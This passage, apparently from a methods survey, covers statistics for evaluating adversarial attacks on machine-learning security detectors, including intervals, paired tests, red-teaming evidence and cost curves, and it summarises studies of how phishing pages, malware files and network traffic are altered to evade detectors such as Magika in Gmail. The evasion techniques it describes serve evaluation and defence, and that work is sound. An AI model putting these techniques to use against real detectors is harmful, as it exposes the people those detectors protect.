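These figures exaggerate the failure, because the AUROC on the reserved half is also an estimate. If both halves are equally noisy, even a perfect interval would contain it only about 83% of the time. Under the same assumption, the default interval would contain it about 76% of the time if the folds were independent, because 1.96 is too small a multiplier for five folds. The actual 55% is still much lower. The study recommends the interval that uses the undivided standard deviation, but its 87%, compared with 83% for a perfect interval, suggests that it is, if anything, slightly too wide.

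*Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, 2024) compared 13 interval methods on 19 prediction problems and recommended only some of them.

#### More folds do not narrow the interval

O'Connell and Speiser (2026) show in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that moving from five folds to ten does little to make the average more precise, even though it doubles the number of fold rates. They divide the variance into sampling variance, which comes from having this dataset and not another, and split noise, which comes from randomly assigning samples to folds. In k-fold cross-validation, every sample is scored equally often and used for training equally often, so the main part of the split noise disappears. The remaining variance is, to a first approximation, the same for any number of folds. Repeated random splits score some samples more often than others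 by chance, which adds noise that k-fold cross-validation avoids.

The theorem covers results averaged over independent observations, so it fits a success rate computed over all malicious samples better than one computed over detected samples, whose number changes with the detector.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli wrote in their 2014 framework that errors from such resampling are typically negligible. This is about right for the error that resampling itself adds. Suppose a fold has 20 malicious files, the attack succeeds on two of them, and the evaluator draws 2,000 test samples from the 20 with replacement. The random draw adds a standard error of only 0.7 percentage points. But having only 20 files in the fold produces a standard error of 6.7 points, ten times as large, and drawing more samples doesn't reduce it.

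The remark does little harm in their spam example, which used 10,000 test emails. With 5,000 attacked emails, the binomial margin is at most 1.4 percentage points, far less than the differences they found between filters. But the remark would be a poor guide for evaluators who use cross-validation because they have few malicious samples.

#### Intervals for different estimands

Part of the disagreement over intervals concerns what they should contain. An evaluator might want the average success rate on new samples of the five detectors trained in cross-validation, or the expected rate of a detector trained on a new dataset. The second varies more because it also depends on which training data were drawn. O'Connell and Speiser note that an interval built from the individual results can be valid for the first target, and that the two targets coincide if the training method is stable enough.

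Stability means that small changes to the training data barely change the outcome. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) reviews the theorems that justify confidence intervals under this condition, and *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025) argues that the losses have to be stable, not the model. For an attacked detector, the loss is whether the attack succeeds. Removing a few training samples could leave the detector's labels on ordinary files nearly unchanged but create a new weakness that an attack exploits, so stable accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable attack success rate.

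### Comparing two detectors

Suppose an evaluator runs the same attack on 500 separate source samples against detectors A and B. It succeeds 60 times against A (12%) and 45 times against B (9%), a difference of 3.0 points. If the evaluator treats these as results from two unrelated sets of samples, the interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 6.8 points, so B's advantage could easily be chance.

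This wastes information, because some samples are hard to disguise from any detector and others are easy. A paired test compares the two results for each sample:

| | Evades B | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| Evades A | 36 | 24 |
| Caught by A | 9 | 431 |

Only the 33 samples on which the detectors' results differ can show which detector is better. If the detectors were equally robust, each of these samples would be equally likely to favour either one. Under that assumption, McNemar's test gives a 1.4% probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed 24 to 9. The margin of error for the difference shrinks to 2.2 points, giving an interval of 0.8 to 5.2 points.

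The test needs a result from both detectors for every sample, so the evaluator should count all malicious samples missed after the attack, not just those caught before it. The samples must also be independent. If the 500 samples were five variants of each of 100 sources and the design effect for the differences were 3, the margin of error would be 3.9 points and the interval would again include zero. The evaluator could then average the differences within each source and test the 100 averages.

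McNemar's test takes the trained detectors as given. To claim that one way of training detectors is better than another, we also have to allow for different training data. Suppose the successes against B in the five folds are 7, 10, 8, 11 and 9, and those against A are as before. The differences are 1, 5, 2, 5 and 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. An ordinary paired t-test divides this standard deviation by $\sqrt{5}$ and gives a p-value of 2.3%, the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. With the Nadeau–Bengio correction, the p-value is 7.5%. The data are good evidence that these particular detectors differ, but weaker evidence that the training methods do.

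Pairing usually makes comparing two rates easier than estimating either one alone, and Bates and colleagues cite theoretical work that supports this. Nearly identical models are an exception. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) studied the Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets some weights to zero. Cross-validated intervals for a single Lasso model were accurate, but intervals for the difference between two Lasso models with slightly different settings missed the true difference far too often.

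They explain this with a measure called relative stability:

$$r = \frac{n\,\gamma}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the training set, $\gamma$ is how much the results change when one training sample changes, and $\sigma^2$ is how much the results vary from one test sample to another. The intervals are reliable if $r$ approaches zero as $n$ grows. For one model, $\sigma^2$ stays roughly constant and $r$ does approach zero. For the difference between two similar models, $\sigma^2$ shrinks so fast that $r$ grows at least as quickly as $\sqrt{n}$, and collecting more data therefore doesn't make the interval reliable.

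Their proofs concern regression without an attacker. The closest parallel for detectors is comparing two settings of the same design, as evaluators do when they tune a defence. Comparing two detectors that rely on different evidence is less likely to cause this problem.

Low success rates make comparison even harder. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each of two systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, the chance is 22.6%. Kaur's calculation assumes unpaired results, so pairing could reduce the number of prompts needed.

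### When no attack succeeds

If none of 100 independent attacks succeeds, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate need not be. A true rate of $p$ produces 100 failures in a row with probability $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives 2.95%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. In general,

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. For 520 attacks without a success, the upper limit is 0.57%.

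Variants of the same source weaken the result here too. If the 100 samples are five variants of each of 20 sources, and all variants of a source have the same outcome, there are effectively only 20 trials and the limit is about 14%. An evaluator can't estimate the correlation from these data because every result is the same, so a cautious one would count sources rather than samples.

#### What a clean result can prove

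An upper limit doesn't show how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur measures this for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from an AI system. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under one, the system fails at an unacceptable rate $p_u$. Under the other, it fails at an acceptable rate $p_s$, which Kaur usually sets at half of $p_u$. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the odds in favour of the unacceptable rate are multiplied by

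$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Suppose the two hypotheses seem equally likely before the test. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by 0.073, so its probability falls from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77 and the probability falls only to about 44%.

| Unacceptable rate | Clean trials needed to halve the odds | Clean trials needed to cut the odds tenfold | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts at this rate |
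|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 99.5% |

How much the odds should fall depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If wrongly approving a system is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying it, and the odds start out even, Kaur's rule requires a hundredfold reduction. That takes 915 clean trials for a rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%. Kaur concludes that current public test sets, with at most 2,100 prompts, are adequate for common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

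For the same reason, a clean result is sometimes stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the single failure is stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result multiplies them by 0.77. At 1% and 0.5%, the clean result is stronger, but even one failure favours the lower rate, because a system with the 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times.

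#### Attacks that cannot tell systems apart

Kaur extends the formula to any testing procedure, including attacks that adapt to the system. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the procedure succeeds against an unsafe system and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. After $n$ independent failures of the procedure, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

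If the procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt cuts the odds that the system is unsafe ninefold. If it succeeds against 90% of both, neither a failure nor a success is evidence of whether the system is safe, because each is equally likely either way. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, five failed attempts cut the odds by a factor of 7.6, less than one failed attempt with the first procedure. An attack success rate gives at most one of these two probabilities, so it isn't enough to determine how informative the attack is.

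If "safe" means resisting the attack used in the test, a detector with a 90% attack success rate is not safe. But an attack that defeats nearly every detector doesn't help an evaluator judge which of two detectors will hold up better against other attackers.

Kaur's $n$ also has a different meaning when the attack adapts, because an expert who sends 100 prompts and adjusts each one in light of the last has completed only one trial. A second trial requires starting again with another operator or random seed and no shared information. Estimating $q_1$ requires a positive control, a system that the testers know to be vulnerable. Testers can make one by planting an evasion in a detector, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with image classifiers. The other probability, $q_0$, is harder to estimate because it requires a system that the testers know to be safe.

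## From success rate to practical evasion

A successful experimental attack on a detector produces an altered file, or sometimes only a list of numbers, that one model labels as benign. The attacker wants to steal passwords, deliver spam or run a program. The altered sample can fail at several points before achieving any of these, and an attack success rate usually measures only the first, whether the sample gets past the model.

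### The chain of conditions

Suppose an evaluator alters the features of 1,000 phishing pages that a detector caught before the attack, and 300 of them now get past it. The attack success rate is 30%. With invented numbers, the rest of the journey might look like this:

| Condition | Pages left | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| S: the altered features fool the detector in the experiment | 300 | 30% of 1,000 |
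| B: the attacker can build a real page with those features | 240 | 80% |
| W: the page still works as a phishing page | 216 | 90% |
| D: the page fools the detector in service | 108 | 50% |
| O: the page gets past the other defences | 72 | 67% |
| V: the person who sees the page enters a password | 36 | 50% |

Only 3.6% of the pages steal a password. In general, the probability of getting through the whole chain is

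$$P(S)\,P(B \mid S)\,P(W \mid S,B)\,P(D \mid S,B,W)\,P(O \mid S,B,W,D)\,P(V \mid S,B,W,D,O)$$

Each factor is a rate among the pages that met all the earlier conditions, because the conditions aren't independent. If the other defences miss 20% of phishing pages in general, an evaluator who used that figure instead of 67% would get 1.1% rather than 3.6%. Pages that fool one detector often fool others that look for the same signs. Dependence can also work against the attacker, as when a change that hides a page from the detector makes a human visitor suspicious.

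Attackers could succeed more often than the product implies. Some of the 700 pages that failed in the experiment might fool the deployed detector, which has different weak points, and attackers may use methods that the evaluator never tried. On the other hand, a page that gets through the whole chain may still cost more to make than the password is worth.

### From altered features to a real page

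Many detectors first convert a page or file into a list of features. Changing the numbers in that list is easy, but a real page or file that produces the new numbers may not exist. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2023), in *Multi-SpacePhish*, measured how much this matters for phishing. They combined two datasets, three learning algorithms and three sets of features (from the web address, the page's HTML code, or both) to make 18 detectors. They trained each detector on 50 random 80:20 splits, which produced 900 models.

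For each dataset they took 100 phishing pages that the best detector had caught, and altered them in 12 ways. The 12 attacks belong to four families, each with a version aimed at the address, the code or both:

| Attack family | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap website attack | The attacker's own page | A rough idea of what detectors measure |
| Advanced website attack | The attacker's own page | The exact thresholds used to compute some features |
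| Preprocessing attack | The features during extraction, within what a real page allows | Access to the inside of the detector |
| Model-input attack | The features just before the model reads them, without limits | Deeper access to the detector |

None of the attacks uses queries. On one dataset, the cheap attack on both address and code lowered the detection rate of a logistic regression detector from 0.86 to 0.36. The rates for a random forest and a neural network fell from nearly 0.95 to about 0.8. On the other dataset, the logistic regression detector failed again, but the rates for the other two hardly changed.

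The model-input attacks were far more effective. On the first dataset, all the detectors that relied on the page's code missed the samples altered this way, but they performed much better when the change was made earlier. An evaluator who edited only the feature list would have concluded that these detectors were useless.

Side effects of real edits explain part of the difference. When a phisher shortens a page's address, for example, some internal links become external, which changes features of the code too. Some edits made pages easier to detect, and the detection rate of a random forest that examined only addresses rose from 0.56 to about 0.84. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti tried to anticipate such side effects in their preprocessing attacks, but their guesses didn't fully match what happened to the real pages. For some detectors, though, the two kinds of attack had similar effects, so a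 feature-level experiment can be a fair approximation if it accounts for how features depend on each other.

They also defend feature-level attacks on the grounds that an attacker who has already compromised the device running the detector may be able to change the detector's features directly. In that case, the success rate from a feature-level experiment is valid, but it applies to a much harder attack.

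For the detectors with all the features, the researchers found a significant drop under the cheap attack in five cases out of six. The exception was the random forest on the second dataset (p = 0.22). They describe it as immune, but the p-value shows only that the test found no clear effect. The neural network's p-value of 0.002 probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats 50 overlapping splits as independent. The Nadeau–Bengio correction addresses this problem. The 100 pages came from the test data of the first split. If the researchers reused them in the later splits without removing them from the training data, each later detector would have trained on about 80 of the originals, which could make the attacks look weaker.

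### Whether the altered item still works

Evaluators have several ways to check that altered malware still works. The easiest is to allow changes only in parts of a file that don't affect what it does, but the evaluator has to identify those parts correctly. Opening the altered file in its intended program shows that the format is valid, but not that the malicious part still runs. The most direct check is to run the original and altered files in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, and compare what they do.

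The sandbox check should also exclude files whose originals do nothing in the sandbox. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 altered files, but 40 of the originals are inactive, perhaps because the malware detects that it isn't on a real victim's computer. Of the other 60, 45 behave the same after alteration, so the preservation rate is 45 of 60, or 75%. Counting the 40 inactive pairs as matches would raise the rate to 85 of 100, or 85%. The evaluator should also run each original twice, since some programs behave differently from one run to the next.

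Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, used the method that takes the least work, restricting the changes. They attacked Magika, a Google model that identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send the file to the right malware scanner. A file that Magika misidentifies may go to a scanner that doesn't check for that kind of malware.

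With no restrictions, changing five bytes fooled Magika on 90% of 1,130 files spanning 113 file types. When the changes had to leave the file valid and working, the attack needed 13 bytes to reach 90%. The restricted test covered only seven common formats, so the gap between 5 and 13 bytes may partly reflect the choice of files. In both cases the success rate reached 100% with enough changes, so requiring the file to keep working didn't prevent the attack.

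Attackers have less freedom to alter network traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that a receiving computer discards packets whose headers contain wrong values, and that changing a packet's contents may remove the commands that made it an attack. Some features describe the target's replies, which the attacker doesn't control. Others depend on each other. For instance, a connection can't last longer while the gaps between packets shrink in both directions.

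They add that studies of altered network packets have not properly tested whether the traffic remains harmful. This is a serious gap, but it means the practical success rate is unknown, not that it is zero.

### Queries and feedback

An intrusion detector sends its alarms to the staff who run the network, so an outsider who submits traffic doesn't learn how the detector classified it. An attack that needs thousands of these answers therefore can't get them. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an attacker who could break into the detector to read its output would have simpler options than a mathematical search.

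Their title is broader than their conclusion. They draw an attack tree, a diagram of everything an attacker would need, and find three routes that might be practical: making blind changes (without feedback), inferring the detector's decisions from indirect signs, and training a surrogate on similar, up-to-date data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise dismisses attacks that compute gradients (the direction in which to change each feature to lower the score fastest) but calls simple blind changes the most practical kind. So the arguments against practicality apply to particular attack methods, and an intrusion detector may still be easy to evade by cruder means.

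Attackers on other kinds of detector sometimes have all the access they need. Google had published Magika, and Nasr and colleagues found that Gmail was using the same model with the same parameters, which made the white-box attack realistic.

Even where attackers can submit queries, the number of queries is a poor measure of effort. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, analysed a 2021 contest in which teams had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. After each query the contestants saw the detector's estimated probability of phishing. Four teams succeeded on every page and detector:

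| Rank | Queries | Time and effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Not described |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries and the fourth team's used by far the most. The order may well be reversed for human effort. The days measure elapsed time, not hours worked, and the winners deliberately waited to see how few queries they needed, because the rules rewarded using fewer. A real attacker with no query limit would probably prefer the automated method.

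### Other defences

A detector is rarely the only obstacle an attacker faces. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence against spam at Facebook. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Classifiers that examine a post's content, the usual targets in research, come last. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer stopped them, so they don't know what to change. The layers also share information. If an account looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, Facebook may limit how often it can post.

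An attack success rate against one of these components is weak evidence of how often the attack would evade the whole system. The 90% that Nasr and colleagues report is how often they fooled Magika, not how often malware got through Gmail. For the full system, they gave a single demonstration, in which Gmail delivered a malicious PDF to an account they controlled. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus products already missed, and prepared it so that Gmail's other rules about file types wouldn't override Magika. The demonstration proves that the route existed, but one success with a hand-picked file isn't enough to estimate how often it would work.

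### Retraining

By the time an attacker uses an altered sample, the operator may have replaced the detector. Nasr and colleagues tested a mild version of this by training a new copy of Magika that differed only in its random starting point and the order of its training data. Samples with ten bytes changed to fool one copy fooled another only 35% of the time.

This protection weakened when the attacker trained several copies and searched for changes that fooled all of them. The success rate against an unseen copy then approached that of a direct attack. The researchers later developed a stronger defence, against which a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google now uses this defence in Gmail.

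elShehaby and Matrawy report that, in intrusion detection experiments, continuous retraining reduced the effect of attacks even though the new training data contained no adversarial samples. Retraining mainly hinders attackers who prepared their samples in advance, since those who can search again after each update only face another detector.

An evaluator can measure the effect during cross-validation by training a second detector in each round, on the same folds but with a different random seed, and counting how many of the samples that evaded the first also evade the second. If 30% of attacks succeed against the first detector and 40% of those also succeed against the second, 12% of all attacks would survive this kind of retraining.

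Whether retraining comes in time depends on the attacker's schedule. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* cites research that found the median phishing campaign lasts under 21 hours. If the operator updates a detector once a week, most campaigns will end before the next update.

### The human victim

A phishing page has to fool a person as well as a detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this with 470 people in the United States. Each saw screenshots of 15 pages from well-known brands, seven legitimate and eight phishing, and rated how legitimate they looked. Half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw adversarial ones. The researchers had made four of the adversarial pages, and the other four were real evasive pages that Apruzzese and colleagues had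 collected from the logs of a commercial detector.

The researchers made their own pages by altering phishing pages in four ways, and used only those that got past a detector that normally caught 98% of phishing. Participants recognised the following shares as phishing:

| Type of phishing page | Recognised by participants |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| All adversarial pages | 62% |
| Altered with typos | 85% |
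| Altered in one of three other ways (extra images, visible password, new background) | 50–56% |
| Real evasive pages | 63% |

Typos were a poor choice for the attacker because they fool about 15% of viewers, while the other alterations fool about half. Suppose adding typos gets 60% of pages past a detector and changing the background gets 40% past. Typos would rank first by attack success rate, but 9% of the pages with typos would get past both the detector and the viewer, compared with about 20% of those with a new background.

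The three less noticeable alterations are worrying because they fooled the detector without making the pages any easier for people to spot than ordinary phishing pages.

The study probably overestimates how well people spot phishing in daily life, because the researchers told participants in advance that they would be looking for it. On the other hand, participants who judged a screenshot to be legitimate would not necessarily have typed in a password. The comparison with real evasive pages is also uncertain, since those pages covered only eight of the 15 brands and some brands may be easier to imitate than others.

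### What attackers do in practice

Evidence about real attackers is scarce. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures in 2022 and found only a handful of entries on evasion or adversarial attacks. They then turned to a security company whose phishing detector uses image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most targeted websites. Two of the researchers had to review about 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked like deliberate evasion.

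The phishers used simple methods. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped the logo or other elements on 20. Some of these tricks are decades old. Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign that anyone had computed a gradient, though they admit this is nearly impossible to tell from the finished page.

The sample of 4,600 pages contains only those that the detector was unsure about, so the 100 pages don't amount to an evasion rate of 2%. The best outcome for the attacker is a page that the detector confidently labels as legitimate, and the analysts never saw those pages.

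Only 5% of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20% experimented on real systems. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues added that just three of the papers gave the cost of an attack in money, and that none included the cost of human work.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris go further and argue that most real applications may not immediately need models that resist adversarial attacks, since other design choices could remove the risk at a lower cost. That may be right for many systems, but it is a risky assumption for detectors, which are built to stop people who want to evade them. Nasr and colleagues present Gmail as a case where a standard gradient-based attack was easier than the usual methods of disguising malware. The industry evidence is also from 2021 and 2022, and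 work that was too laborious for attackers then may be much easier to automate now.

### When a low success rate is enough

An attacker who succeeds 5% of the time and makes 50 independent tries has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate per page is normal for someone who sends thousands of phishing pages, and it doesn't deter them.

If the first alarm permanently blocks the attacker, the chance stays at 5%. Real systems lie in between. Facebook's limits on suspicious accounts make later tries less likely to succeed than earlier ones, but an attacker with many accounts can partly get around them.

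An attack that takes little effort can therefore matter more than one that takes a lot, even if its effect is smaller. When Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) presented *SpacePhish*, the original version of the study with 18 detectors, they asked their audience whether they had ever read a paper about an attack that was 3% effective. Researchers have little reason to publish such a paper. But if a phisher puts up 10,000 pages, a change that takes a few lines of code and lowers the detection rate by three percentage points gets 300 more of them through.

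Changes that take little effort sometimes sharply reduce detection too. In the extended study, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti tried 11 further edits that visitors can't see. The most effective one lowered a random forest's detection rate from 0.945 to 0.037. Picking the best of 11 inflates the result a little, but far too little to explain a drop that large. They also tried the edit on the eight detectors from the 2022 edition of the evasion contest. It reduced the reported phishing probability from about 0.9 to 0.02 on two of them and had practically no effect on four others. A phisher without feedback wouldn't know which kind of detector will check a given page, but could use the edit anyway because it takes almost no effort.

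### Success as a function of cost

A single attack success rate leaves out what the attacker had to spend. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* puts cost at the centre of the measurement. For a phishing page $x$ that the detector $f$ catches, the minimal evasion cost is the price of the cheapest set of changes that gets it labelled as legitimate:

$$\text{MEC}(x) = \min\{\,C(x \to x') : f(x') = \text{legitimate}\,\}$$

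where $C(x \to x')$ is the total cost of turning $x$ into $x'$. The survival rate at a budget $B$ is the share of detected pages whose minimal cost is higher than $B$:

$$S(B) = P(\text{MEC}(x) > B)$$

The attack success rate at that budget is $1 - S(B)$. Plotting it for every budget gives a curve instead of one number.

The researchers used a public dataset of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features that can be suspicious, neutral or legitimate. They assigned each change a cost based on how long it takes. Changes to the page itself, which a phisher can make within a day, have a cost of 1 or 2, while changes that take weeks, such as building up a site's traffic, have a cost of 4 or 8. The attacker could only make features look more legitimate. The researchers then found the exact minimal cost of evasion for each of 300 pages that all four of their classifiers had caught, using a search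 that always extends the lowest-cost combination of changes so far.

The four classifiers ranged from logistic regression to large collections of decision trees. All had AUROCs of at least 0.979, yet each had the median evasion cost of 2 mentioned earlier. Three features accounted for 96% of the changes in the lowest-cost evasions of logistic regression, and for 82% to 89% with the other three classifiers. The more sophisticated models were better at telling ordinary pages apart but barely harder to evade.

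The researchers then kept only eight features, most of them slow to change, and assumed that a phisher couldn't make the slow ones look fully legitimate at all. For the classifiers built from decision trees, the median cost among pages that could still evade detection remained 2. The curve shows what the median conceals:

| Attacker's budget | Success rate, all 30 features | Success rate, eight features and stricter costs |
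|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72–78% | 58% |
| 4 | 97–98% | 81% |
| 18 | 100% | 81–83% |

With all the features, nearly every page evades the detector once the attack budget reaches 4. With the restricted set, the curve levels off, and between 17% and 19% of pages can't evade the detector even at the highest budget tested. Restricting the features lowered accuracy on ordinary pages by about five or six percentage points. One of the eight features was still easy to change, and nearly all the lowest-budget evasions started with it.

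The paper attributes the shared median to a lower limit on the cost of evasion. If a share $\alpha$ of the detected pages can evade a classifier through one change of the lowest possible cost, then at least a share $\alpha$ of them have that minimal evasion cost, whatever the type of classifier. This is true almost by definition. It doesn't rule out a better classifier, because $\alpha$ depends on the classifier as well as on the features. The more informative result is that four quite different models had about the same low evasion cost when measured.

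The median of 2 is meaningful only under the assumed costs. Doubling the cost of changes to the page doubled the median to 4 for the one classifier tested this way. The experiment changed features rather than real pages, so it doesn't show whether each combination of features is possible or whether the page would still fool anyone. The features come from a dataset published in 2015, and the results come from a single split.

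A curve of success rate against cost allows comparisons that a single rate can't support. Suppose attacks on detector A succeed 10% of the time at $1 per page and 90% at $10, while attacks on detector B succeed 30% of the time at $1 and 40% at $10. A is the better choice against mass phishing, where attackers can spend little on each page, but B is better against a patient spy who can spend more. An evaluator who tested attacks at only one of these costs would prefer the same detector for both uses.

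The curve also shows which attacks are worth carrying out. If a page that gets past the detector earns the phisher $5 on average, a change that costs 10 cents and raises the success rate by three percentage points brings in 15 cents, for a profit of 5 cents a page. A custom attack that costs $10 and raises the success rate by 80 points brings in $4 and loses $6, even though it looks far more dangerous in a table of success rates. But most of that $10 may be development work that the phisher can reuse. If all of it is, spreading it over 1,000 pages reduces the cost to one cent a page and makes the custom attack much more profitable than the 10-cent change.

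Cross-validation needs only a small change to produce such a curve. For each sample in the scoring fold, the evaluator records the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded, instead of a 1 or a 0, and then averages the success rate at each budget across folds. An exact search for the minimum is feasible with 30 simple features but not with real files, where the attack may miss the smallest sufficient budget, so a measured curve tends to overstate the budget that evasion requires. Against one classifier in the phishing experiment, a simpler search limited to 50 queries failed on 30% of pages at a budget of 2, compared with 22% for the exact search.
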